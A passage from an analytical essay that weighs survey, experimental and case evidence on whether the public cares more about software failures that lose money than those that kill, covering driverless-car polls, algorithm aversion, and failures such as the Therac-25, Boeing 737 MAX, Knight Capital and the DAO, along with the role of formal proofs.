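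Gallup also found falling confidence. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James compares polls from 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who think roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% to 58%, while the share who would choose all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%. Waymo drove most of its miles between those two polls, so its record seems to have persuaded few people. However, pollsters ask about "driverless cars" in general, and outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, so someone who distrusts the whole category isn't necessarily wrong.

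Batur and Pendyala report that 72% of people who have ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of that difference must arise because people who are already comfortable with the cars are more likely to try them. Regional figures partly avoid this problem, because people rarely choose where to live based on access to robotaxis. In YouGov's survey, 22% of people in the western states, where many of the cars operate, were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. The regions differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with people growing used to the cars.

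The share of Americans who say they have ridden in a driverless car is 4% in YouGov's survey, 5% in Pew's, 7% in the Heartbeat survey and 10% in Gallup's, which is the oldest of the four. Some respondents are probably counting cars that had a driver.

Together, these polls are strong evidence against the idea that people are unconcerned about the safety of driving software. YouGov found that 69% are worried about the use of driverless cars and 71% want more regulation of them. Democrats and Republicans hardly differ, with 31% and 35% very worried. But telling a pollster you are "very worried" takes no effort, and respondents may not have thought about the subject before that day. The claim is also a comparison, so testing it requires measuring worry about money as well.

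### Safety and money on the same list

The Greater London Authority (GLA) gave people both kinds of concern to choose from. For GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), YouGov asked 1,053 Londoners in June to pick up to three main concerns about driverless taxis:

| Concern | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Response to unexpected situations | 48% |
| Road danger or collisions | 41% |
| System failure or technical problems | 39% |
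| No human driver | 28% |
| New technology, not yet fully tested | 28% |
| Job losses | 25% |
| Hacking | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
| Privacy | 7% |

Londoners put safety well ahead of money here. The list favours safety a little, because it has several items expressing much the same fear and only two about income or spending. But even the third safety item scored 14 points higher than job losses.

Job losses rank higher in other surveys. When YouGov asked Americans to pick any number of disadvantages of riding in a driverless taxi, technical malfunctions and job losses for drivers tied at 59%. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses more than anything else about the cars. The London survey's limit of three choices may explain part of the difference, because respondents had to leave out lesser concerns, which for some people may have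 included job losses.

KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes a University of California San Diego analysis of answers from 4,631 members of Pew's survey panel. About 85% believed that driverless cars would lead to job losses, and 62% said they probably or definitely would not want to ride in one. These figures don't show that people care more about jobs than about crashes, because neither measures worry. People can expect job losses without being troubled by them, and some people would rather not ride in a driverless car simply because they like driving or talking to a driver.

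Bautista and colleagues found that about 60% of adults across the 29 countries were worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, slightly more than the 57% who were uncomfortable in a driverless car. The difference means little because the two questions used different scales. "Worried" covers the top two of five answers to the jobs question, while "uncomfortable" covers 0 to 3 on the car question's scale from 0 to 10. If the researchers had also counted 4 as uncomfortable, that group might have been larger than the group worried about jobs.

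Job losses are also a poor stand-in for the financial loss in the claim, which is about money lost when software goes wrong. Taxi drivers lose work when driving software is good enough to replace them, so someone who fears this may well want the software to fail.

### Identity theft and murder

Crime surveys allow a closer comparison because they ask about losing money and being killed in the same words. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that 69% of Americans worry frequently or occasionally about identity theft, 53% about scammers tricking them into giving away financial information, and only 22% about being murdered. The gap was similar when Gallup (2009) first included identity theft, with 66% worrying about it at least occasionally, compared with around 20% for murder. More people also worry frequently about identity theft (39%) than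 about murder (12%), according to Gallup (2023).

At first sight, this supports the claim. More people worry about losing money than about losing their lives.

The difference in how often the two crimes happen can explain this even if nobody values money above life. Suppose that one person in 10 suffers identity theft in a given year and one in 20,000 is murdered, which is roughly the scale in the United States. Identity theft is then 2,000 times as likely. Someone who considers being murdered 1,000 times as bad, and who worries in proportion to chance multiplied by harm, should still worry twice as much about identity theft. People also get more regular reminders of identity theft than of murder, such as a letter from the bank or a strange charge on a card.

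Lopez and Graham (2026), in *Fear of Crime in the U.S.*, surveyed 2,000 US adults and measured worry and perceived likelihood separately, which makes it possible to check part of this explanation. Twice as many people were very or extremely worried about identity theft (20%) as about murder (10%), but more than three times as many thought identity theft was likely to happen to them (about 20%, compared with 6%). People therefore worry more about murder relative to how likely they think it is, and Lopez and Graham found that murder was among the offences with the largest gaps between fear and perceived risk.

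They also asked about some dangers other than crime, which is the most useful part of the survey for testing the claim:

| Event | At least a little worried |
|---|---|
| Personal health crisis | 85% |
| Serious car accident | 81% |
| Identity theft | 77% |
| Burglary while nobody is home | 71% |
| Online theft | 71% |
| Murder | 43% |
| Sexual assault | 37% |
| Being struck by lightning | 34% |

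More people worry about a serious car accident than about identity theft. The difference is only four points, but it removes most of the support that the murder figures seemed to give the claim. People worry about a common, familiar physical danger at least as much as they worry about fraud.

The lightning figure shows that the bar for worry is low, since a third of Americans will admit to being a little worried about almost anything. A serious car accident also costs money, so worry about one isn't purely a fear of injury. The survey also has no question about software. A thief commits identity theft, usually by exploiting a person or a weak system, and the car in the accident presumably has a human driver.

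### Choosing between an algorithm and an expert

Surveys can't show what people do when a choice costs them something. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants' choices did cost them something. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm despite knowing that it performs better than the human alternative.

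The participants were 143 students at a university in Wolfsburg, Germany, the home of Volkswagen, and 60 of them were studying vehicle technology. Each student played the owner of a business and chose either an algorithm or a human expert to carry out a service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. They received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service succeeded. To determine whether it did, they drew a card from a pack of ten. Choosing the expert therefore cost them an average of 40 cents.

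Only the story varied between students, who each saw one of six services. Three services had possibly serious consequences (driving passengers, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files), and three had mostly trivial ones (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). Filiz and colleagues predicted that students would think harder about the serious tasks and so choose the algorithm more often.

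Instead, 35 of 71 students (49%) rejected the algorithm in the serious tasks, compared with 21 of 72 (29%) in the trivial ones. For the driving service, 12 of 25 rejected it. The 20-point difference between serious and trivial tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 36 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. If 49% of people rejected the algorithm, about 349 of every thousand serious tasks would fail, compared with 300 if everyone used it.

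This is one way concern can exceed the risk. The more a mistake matters, the more people insist on having a human in charge, even when the human makes more mistakes. A city whose residents keep robotaxis out because they are anxious about safety could have more road deaths as a result.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to real cars. Nobody's life was at stake, and a failed taxi ride cost a student the same €4 as a bad recipe. A driving service that fails three times in ten is also hard to take seriously, and some students may have refused to approve one regardless of the payment. The six services also differed in more than seriousness. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of splitting them into two groups of three, and only the split by seriousness was statistically significant. But one arbitrary split, with driving, criminal files and recipes on one side, came close to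 significance.

None of the six services put a customer's savings at risk, so the experiment compares software whose mistakes can be deadly with software whose mistakes are trivial. Filiz and colleagues mention an earlier study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, which varied the consequences of an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying somebody a job or a loan, and found that their size had no effect on aversion to the algorithm. Participants in that study weren't paid according to their performance and had no clear evidence that the algorithm was better, so the two results can't show that people react differently to deadly and costly mistakes.

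### How much safer than a human driver

Researchers can also ask people how safe a driverless car has to be before they will accept it. Filip, Capua and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, cite a survey in which people expected these cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers, and also expected road deaths to fall by a factor of about 100.

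Making cars five times as safe prevents 80% of deaths, and making them 100 times as safe prevents 99%. Both factors match the results of *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which treats them as separate standards. Liu and colleagues asked 499 people to judge traffic risks of various sizes, with some judging self-driving cars and others judging human-driven ones. They then compared the levels of risk that equal shares of each group would accept. To be merely tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable at a factor of 100.

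It is much harder to prove that a fleet meets these standards than to prove that it matches human drivers. With the US death rate used earlier, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the distances a fleet would have to drive without a single death are:

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Four times as safe | 0.27 | 1.1 billion |
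| Five times as safe | 0.22 | 1.4 billion |
| 100 times as safe | 0.011 | 27.5 billion |

At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, the factor of four would take about six years and the factor of 100 about 150 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is between a fifth and a sixth of the human benchmark. Waymo has arguably already passed the factor of four for injuries, though most people evidently don't know this or don't believe it.

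Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in a paper also titled *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, ran three experiments with 4,566 people to study why someone would turn down a car twice as safe as the average driver. One cause they found is algorithm aversion. Another is that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't seem safer than they are. The YouGov results may reflect the same belief, since 65% of respondents thought an average driver was safer than a driverless car, while 72% thought they themselves were.

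Some of this demand is reasonable. The human average includes drunk drivers, so a sober, careful driver would take on extra risk by switching to a car that was only slightly safer than average. Passengers also can't do anything about a software fault, whereas drivers feel that they can protect themselves by paying attention. But a standard of four or five times as safe can also lead to avoidable deaths. If a fleet could halve deaths today and the public made it wait until it could reduce them by 80%, people would die in the meantime whom the fleet could have saved.

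Whatever the reasons, people demand more safety from driving software than from human drivers, so they probably care whether the software is safe. This doesn't show whether they fear death more than financial loss, since they might be just as demanding about a program that manages their pension.

### Numbness to large death tolls

People can also care too little about a risk, especially when it kills many people. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, calls this psychic numbing.

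Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a grant of $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that threatened 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that threatened 290,000. The grant was the same in both cases, so these answers imply that a saved life is worth about $1,100 in the first and $100 in the second. People seem to have given more weight to the share of victims saved than to the number.

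A single victim can attract more sympathy than a statistic about millions. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and the chance to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave an average of $2.38, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced the average donation to $1.43.

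This may lead people to worry too little about ordinary driving and too much about driverless cars. Most of the 32,719 American road deaths in 2013 involved human drivers. The deaths occurred one or two at a time and rarely made national news. Preventing 300 of them would reduce the total by less than 1%, which, judging by the grant experiment, would impress few people. If a robotaxi hits a child, however, reporters can give the child's age and school and describe exactly what the car did.

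After several widely covered incidents with automated vehicles, a 2018 AAA survey found that 64% of millennial drivers were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 49% a few months earlier, Automotive Fleet reported. The crashes were evidence that the technology was immature, so some of the increase was justified, but a few incidents could hardly show that the risk had changed so much.

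Numbness to deaths doesn't by itself show that people care more about money, because they grow numb to large sums too. A simple model makes the point. Suppose that the felt seriousness of *n* deaths grows with the square root of *n*:

$$v(n) = \sqrt{n}$$

A hundred deaths then feel only ten times as serious as one. If the same curve applies to dollars, a loss of $100 million feels only ten times as serious as one of $1 million, and numbness affects both kinds of harm equally. Numbness would support the claim only if feelings about deaths levelled off faster than feelings about money. The grant and donation experiments did not test this, since neither varied the size of a financial loss.

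### Refusing to trade lives for money

Most people dislike the idea of setting a price on a life. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy named Johnny and saving the hospital $1 million. In another version, only one donor liver was available, and the administrator had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy.

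Participants condemned the administrator who kept the money. They thought better of an administrator who agonised over a choice between two children, but worse of one who took a long time to choose between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny in the end, because merely considering that trade offended them.

This appears to be strong evidence that people put lives ahead of money. Refusing to compare the two can also make people more worried than the risk warrants, because they have no way of deciding when a car is safe enough. Any remaining risk looks like a company putting profit before people. W. Kip Viscusi found a similar reaction among mock jurors in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). They tended to award higher punitive damages against a carmaker that had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement than against one that had done no such analysis.

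But the same refusal can leave concern behind the risk. A robotaxi company has to decide how fast its cars should pass a row of parked vehicles. Slower cars take longer over each trip and carry fewer passengers, so whoever picks the speed is trading some risk to children against time and revenue. If nobody may mention the trade, it disappears into a software setting, where the public can't object to it. (Regulators do make such trades openly, using an official value for small reductions in the risk of death.)

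People also accept these trades in their own lives without much distress, as when they buy cheaper cars with fewer safety features or drive faster to save ten minutes. So an experiment about a named child probably exaggerates how strictly they put safety first when the victim is unknown and the risk is small. Driving software poses a small risk to unknown people until a crash happens and there is a named victim. The same person could be fairly relaxed about a car's safety before the crash and outraged by it afterward.

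### Comparing deadly and costly software directly

None of these surveys and experiments asks people to weigh software that can kill against software that can lose money. Lopez and Graham's comparison of worries comes closest, since the same people rated car accidents and identity theft on the same scale, but neither item mentions software. The London poll is about software, but its only financial items are lost jobs and the price of a ride. The Wolfsburg experiment compared a grave mistake with a dull date or a disappointing lunch.

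A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could tell one randomly assigned group that a fault in a car's braking software kills one user in 100,000 a year, and tell another that a fault in a banking app empties the account of one user in 100,000 a year. Participants would then say how worried they were, how much extra they would pay for a version proved free of the fault, and how large a fine the maker deserved. These questions correspond to the three meanings of public concern, and they might well produce conflicting results.

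With equal odds, the deadly fault would almost certainly cause more alarm, showing that people care more about a death than about an empty account. But the claim is about the software people actually use, where small financial losses are common and deaths are rare, so a second pair of groups should read realistic figures. If people worried more about the banking app only in that version, the reason would be how often it fails. If they worried more about it even at equal odds, the claim would have its first solid support from an experiment of this kind.

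## Deadly and costly software failures compared

Survey respondents only imagine failures. After a real failure, somebody has to pay compensation, and somebody has to decide whether the software keeps running and whether to check the next version more carefully. Eight well-known failures give some idea of how those decisions turn out. Five killed or injured people, or may have done: the Therac-25 radiation machine, Toyota cars that accelerated unexpectedly, the Boeing 737 MAX, and self-driving cars operated by Uber and Cruise. The other three lost money: Intel's faulty Pentium processor, the trading firm Knight Capital, and the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

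If people care less about deadly software than about costly software, the deadly failures should have led to lower payments, slower shutdowns and fewer proofs than the costly ones.

### Three faults that a proof could have caught

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six cancer patients massive overdoses, some more than 100 times the intended dose. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) traces the accidents to parts of the software that ran at the same time without proper coordination. The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If the operator chose X-rays by mistake and switched to electrons within about eight seconds, one part of the program registered the change and another did not. The machine then fired the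 strong beam without the target in place.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had a short safety requirement, "never fire the strong beam unless the target is in place". Earlier models enforced it with mechanical interlocks. AECL relied on software instead, which was cheaper, according to Fleischman and Crawford's *Once Again, We Need to Ask*. A model checker that let the operator press any key at any moment would have had a good chance of finding the fatal sequence. Model checkers found a similar timing fault in Zenuity's lane-change module.

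Bernardi and colleagues count six deaths, which is probably too many. According to the standard investigation, which Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published in 1993, one of the six patients died of her cancer and two others survived their injuries, leaving three who died of their injuries.

Intel's fault was in arithmetic. The Pentium divided numbers with the help of a lookup table, and five entries in the table were missing. As a result, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Only about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong, so random tests could easily miss the fault, and Intel estimated that an ordinary user would meet it once in 27,000 years. A proof has no such difficulty, because the requirement is the definition of division:

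$$q \times d = n \quad \text{(up to rounding)}$$

When an investor withdrew money, The DAO's program sent the money and then reduced the investor's balance. But an investor could be another program, which could respond to the payment by requesting a second withdrawal before its balance changed. An attacker with a balance of 10 units could withdraw it 30 times this way and collect 300. In June 2016 somebody used this trick to take about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, worth more than $50 million. The property to prove is that no investor ever receives more than their balance, and reducing the balance before sending the money would have made it true.

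Even smaller mistakes can trap money on a blockchain. Bernardi and colleagues describe IRON, a digital currency that holders could exchange for dollars' worth of other currencies as long as the price of a companion currency was greater than zero. In June 2021 that price collapsed so far that the program rounded it to zero. Holders could no longer redeem their IRON, and $272 million is still stuck. The choice of ">" over "≥", which Bernardi and colleagues call the root cause of the fiasco, explains why the money is stuck, but using "≥" would not have prevented the sell-off that started the collapse.

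### Four faults that a proof might have missed

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to tip the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor failed on two planes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Bernardi and colleagues stress that MCAS "performed as designed", so a proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded.

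Boeing's mistake was to accept a design that depended on one sensor. Fleischman and Crawford report that Boeing had calculated that this kind of failure would happen once in 223 trillion flight hours. The MAX fleet flew 118,000 hours in its first year. At that pace, Boeing's estimate implied one failure in almost 1.9 billion years, but two happened in under five months. Trying to prove that no single failed sensor could make the plane dive would have produced a counterexample almost immediately. Someone at Boeing had raised the single sensor as a problem three years before the crashes.

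Knight Capital's failure came from how it installed its software. On 1 August 2012 the company updated its trading program, but one of its eight servers did not receive the new code. The update reused an old switch, which on the eighth server still turned on a function that Knight had abandoned. In 45 minutes the company made about 4 million unintended trades and lost between $440 million and $460 million. A proof about the new program would have applied only to the seven servers running it, so an engineer would also have had to prove or check that all eight were running it.

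Uber's crash is harder to classify. In March 2018 one of its test cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms, so when the system finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, enough time for a car at 40 mph to travel about 18 metres.

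A model checker could have found the labeling problem if the model had let labels change in every cycle and the specification had required the car to brake for anything moving into its path. The engineers chose the one-second wait deliberately, so a specification they wrote might well have permitted it.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, and a proof that the car always does so would have been correct. A rule against moving with a person underneath the car would have depended on detecting her, and perception is the hardest part of the system to prove anything about.

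So whether a software failure killed people has little to do with whether a proof would have helped. A proof would have helped with the Therac-25, as it would have with the Intel and DAO failures. It would have helped less with Boeing's failure or Knight's, because the code did what somebody had asked of it in a situation they had dismissed or overlooked.

### What NASA found in Toyota's code

Toyota's case is difficult because nobody has established that software caused the harm. From the early 2000s, drivers complained that their cars had sped up by themselves. People reported 89 deaths in complaints to NHTSA, which they could file without proof that the car was at fault. Investigators traced some crashes to floor mats that trapped the accelerator, and Toyota recalled other cars for pedals that stuck. The evidence is therefore weaker than Bernardi and colleagues suggest when they attribute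 89 deaths to these incidents and write that a software error "in fact" caused the malfunction.

NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronics. NASA's engineers scanned more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's throttle software with programs that detect common coding errors. They also built models of the parts that run at the same time and analyzed them with a model checker. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that would explain the dangerous cases. They added that this did not clear the software, since a system that complex might contain faults they had missed.

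Experts for injured drivers later studied the code too and were much more critical. They found that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, without warning the driver. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury accepted this explanation for a crash that had killed one woman and injured another, and awarded $1.5 million for each of them. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. The verdict is evidence that the software could fail in this way and that the jury believed it had done so in this crash, but it doesn't establish what happened in hundreds of others.

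The dispute also shows the difference between looking for faults and proving there are none. NASA applied formal tools to selected parts of finished code that nobody had designed to be proved correct. If Toyota had started with a requirement such as "the throttle closes within half a second if any one task stops" and written the program so that a tool could prove it met that requirement, the argument in Oklahoma would have been much narrower.

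### What Toyota paid owners and the injured

Millions of owners who never had an accident sued Toyota because the scare had reduced the value of their cars. In December 2012, Toyota announced a settlement worth more than $1 billion. About $500 million of that was cash for owners. The rest included lawyers' fees, longer warranties, and free software that makes the brake override the accelerator, though people often cite the whole amount as payment to owners for lost value.

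Toyota also settled hundreds of lawsuits over deaths and injuries, mostly for undisclosed sums. If it settled 400 for an average of $1.25 million, these plaintiffs would have received $500 million, as much as the owners. The real total could be well above or below that, so nobody outside the company can say which group received more.

Payments per person, however, were much larger for victims than for car owners. The Oklahoma jury awarded $1.5 million for each victim, while some owners could claim between $37.50 and $125. A small loss in value across millions of cars adds up to a large sum, even when each owner gets very little.

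Toyota's largest known penalty was the $1.2 billion it paid the US government in 2014. Bernardi and colleagues cite this amount as the economic cost of the suspected software fault, but the government had accused Toyota of misleading the public about the floor mats and pedals.

### What Boeing paid airlines and families

Boeing's 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice looks like better evidence for the claim. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Higginson, 2023), an appeals court ruling, confirms that Boeing had to pay $1.77 billion to its airline customers, $500 million into a fund for the families of the dead, and a fine of $243.6 million. About 70% of the money went to airlines and 20% to families.

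The balance has since changed. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme against fraud. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December, as U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records. Boeing and the prosecutors then signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), under which the company pays the families more:

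| Recipient | 2021 agreement | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | – |
| Families of the dead | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| US government (fine) | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Boeing's own compliance and safety work | – | at least $455 million |

The families' share is now $944.5 million, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Airlines still get nearly twice as much in total.

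Neither figure covers all the compensation. AviTrader's report on the 2021 agreement described the $1.77 billion as part of a continuing effort to compensate airlines, and the families' $500 million as additional compensation. Families could also sue. According to Virginia Business, Boeing has settled more than 90% of the dozens of lawsuits over the crashes and has paid billions of dollars in compensation altogether. Most settlement terms are secret, but three cases have ended in jury awards, which La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) lists as $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026.

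The families' total would pass $1.77 billion if lawsuits brought in an average of $2.4 million per victim, less than a tenth of the smallest of those awards. Settlements may be much lower than jury awards, but the families have quite likely received more than $1.77 billion. Whether they have received more than the airlines is unknown.

Boeing's payment to the airlines covered their losses from the grounding of the MAX, according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*. Regulators kept the plane on the ground for 20 months (Fortune, 2024) to prevent more deaths. Much of this payment was therefore a cost of putting safety first, and it would have been smaller if regulators had cared less about it.

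The criminal case gives the claim more support. Prosecutors charged Boeing with defrauding its regulator, not with causing deaths. Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration that MCAS would operate only at high speeds. It then changed the design so that MCAS could operate during takeoff and landing, and concealed the change from the officials who decide how much training pilots need. Those officials approved a course that pilots could take on a tablet. Training in a flight simulator could have cost tens of millions of dollars more, according to Higginson.

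No court has tried the company on that charge. The judge who dismissed the case in November 2025 agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reported, but said that the law gave him little choice. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) left the decision in place. The opinion mentions "$1.1 billion in fines", but that figure evidently includes the families' compensation and the money Boeing must spend on itself. The new fine is $243.6 million. In 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the whole crisis at about $18.4 billion, according to Bernardi and colleagues. Both fines together come to less than 3% of that, far less than Boeing lost through the grounding, the halted production and the compensation.

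### How quickly the software stopped

Knight had the fastest shutdown, but it was losing about $10 million a minute from its own account and could watch it happen. Where the software stopped at all, the other cases took anything from a few hours to most of two years:

| Case | Harm | From the first known harm to a halt | Use of proofs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | six overdoses | about 20 months | no clear change at the maker |
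| Toyota | disputed | no general halt | NASA checked parts of the code |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths | four and a half months | redesign and more testing |
| Uber | one death | one day | a written safety case |
| Cruise | one serious injury | 22 days in California | no known change |
| Intel | wrong answers | chips stayed in use | much more proof |
| Knight Capital | at least $440 million | 45 minutes | no known change |
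| The DAO | over $50 million | within hours | new tools and specialist firms |

AECL kept the Therac-25 in use for so long partly by denying that the machine could be at fault. It told one hospital that an overdose was impossible. After a later accident, it claimed that a repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, though it had not found the real cause. American and Canadian regulators did not tell hospitals to stop routine treatment until February 1987. Boeing also denied at first that its software was involved. Regulators grounded the MAX within days of its second crash, but the first had already killed 189 people.

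These delays are alarming, but Intel was also slow to respond to a fault that was costly rather than deadly. It had known about its chips' division errors for months before a mathematics professor publicised them at the end of October 1994. At first it offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed accurate arithmetic. Just before Christmas, it gave in and offered a replacement to anyone who asked, at a cost of $475 million. The DAO theft was over in hours, and about a month later most of the Ethereum network agreed to change the blockchain's history so that investors could get their money back, a kind of remedy that doesn't exist for radiation burns.

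Cruise is the clearest counterexample to the claim. Its car did not kill anyone, and a human driver had caused the original collision. Yet California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the collision, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, while its known fines totaled a little over $2 million.

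California's decision was based on both the injury and the regulator's accusation that Cruise had withheld the fact that its car dragged the woman. But Boeing also hid information, and its much deadlier product flew again. Much of the difference is probably due to how many people relied on each company. San Francisco could immediately manage without Cruise's cars, as Tempe could without Uber's, but airlines had built their schedules around the MAX, and millions of people had a Pentium on their desks. In all these cases, the disruption that stopping would cause predicts the speed of the response at least as well as the kind of harm does.

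### The trouble with famous failures

Eight cases cannot establish how society treats software failures in general, because people remember them for being unusual. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, list 16 failures, five of which directly caused deaths, and say they chose ones that they can discuss in lectures and that interest their students. They omit the details of the Ariane 5 rocket explosion because academics have told the story so often that it bores students. Such a list is fine for teaching, but adding up its deaths and financial losses would reveal little about software failures as a whole.

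Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become famous than others. When a bug kills one hospital patient, the death may look ordinary, and a bank can refund a customer without telling anyone. Secret settlements hide much of what companies paid, particularly for deaths and injuries, so payments to owners and airlines look larger by comparison than they are.

Some software failures that cost only money could have been deadly. In December 2019, Boeing's uncrewed Starliner capsule missed its intended orbit because its clock was off by 11 hours, and the failed mission cost about $410 million. During the flight, engineers found and corrected another software fault that could have destroyed the capsule on its return. If the capsule had carried a crew and engineers had found the fault slightly later, the software might have killed people.

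Similarly, a signalling system for four London Underground lines did not meet its safety and performance requirements in late tests, and Transport for London eventually put the extra cost at about £1 billion. Nobody died, because testing found the problems first. In a society that is very careful about software that could kill people, more of the failures will be costly rather than deadly, so counting each kind will make that society appear to worry mainly about money.

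The cases also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of deaths. Boeing and Knight differ in size, age, competition, regulators and the number of people who depended on them. A better study would start from a complete list, such as every car recall for software and every serious software fault at banks over ten years, and compare failures of similar size.

### Who pays for proofs

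Intel is probably the best-known example of a company that turned to proof after a failure lost it money. It built up teams to verify arithmetic, and by the time of its Core i7 processors in 2008, formal proofs had replaced much of the testing of the parts that carry out calculations. In 1995 its competitor AMD brought in academics to prove that the division routine of its next processor was correct, without waiting for a failure of its own.

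Smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer money on blockchains, followed a similar course after 2016. Researchers and new companies built tools to find the DAO's fault and others like it. One company, Runtime Verification, proved properties of the contract that Ethereum's users have since used to deposit currency worth tens of billions of dollars. Many contracts are still released without any proof, as IRON's failure suggests.

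Engineers also use proofs widely in software whose failure can kill people, which weakens the claim. Bernardi and colleagues report that a signalling system developed with the B-method, in which engineers derive a program from its specification in proven steps, runs on more than 100 metro lines. Airbus has replaced some tests of safety-critical code with proofs, beginning with the A380, A400M and A350. Dassault, which makes business jets, used a proof tool on flight-control software in 2004. The tool could handle 85% of the required conditions and saved about one month of one person's work on each new release.

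In medical devices, the Therac-25's field, Philips also used a formal design method for parts of its X-ray machines. In one subsystem, code generated by that method had about a quarter as many defects per line as code written by hand, and engineers produced about three times as much of it.

Bernardi and colleagues wrote their chapter to argue for formal verification, so they had no reason to look for projects where it was a waste of money. Some of the savings they cite are forecasts or estimates. The fivefold return for a European railway project is a projection, and Airbus has not published its savings. The bias toward successful projects affects financial and safety-critical examples alike. The examples still show that companies in both groups pay for proofs, but not how much each group spends.

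### Why they pay

One explanation is that companies buy proofs to avoid losing their own money. If a proof would reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, a company facing a loss like Intel's $475 million should be willing to pay up to 1% of that amount, or $4.75 million, for the proof. A company facing a loss like Boeing's should be willing to pay up to $184 million. By this reasoning, aircraft makers have a stronger financial motive to buy proofs than chip makers do, even if they place no value on passengers' lives.

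Direct losses do not explain the Knight case, however. Few trading firms are known to prove their software correct, although an error can ruin them within hours. Proof is most attractive when nothing simpler can contain the damage, and trading firms have a cheaper safeguard in a separate limit that blocks orders once losses or trading volumes become too large. Knight had no such automatic limit.

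Attackers provide another motive for formal proof. Intel could reasonably argue that its customers would rarely encounter the bad divisions, since only one in nine billion random pairs of numbers triggered them. If somebody could have stolen money with each wrong answer, the rarity would not have mattered, because a thief would look up a bad pair and use it repeatedly. This reasoning fits smart contracts very well, and it also fits payment cards and encryption. Thales, for example, proved security properties of more than 7,000 lines of code for smart cards, checking over 52,000 separate conditions. But thieves don't profit from train collisions, so attackers cannot explain the proofs in railway signalling. Very few drivers near a self-driving car are searching for the exact movement that makes it crash, though some may drive badly.

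The explanation that fits most of the cases is much less dramatic. People prove things about software when it is small enough and they can say precisely what it should do:

| Software | Main harm | Attackers likely? | Clear requirement? | Rules favour proof? | Regular use of proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor arithmetic | money | no | yes | no | yes |
| Smart contracts | money | yes | often | no | sometimes |
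| Share trading | money | sometimes | partly | no | rarely |
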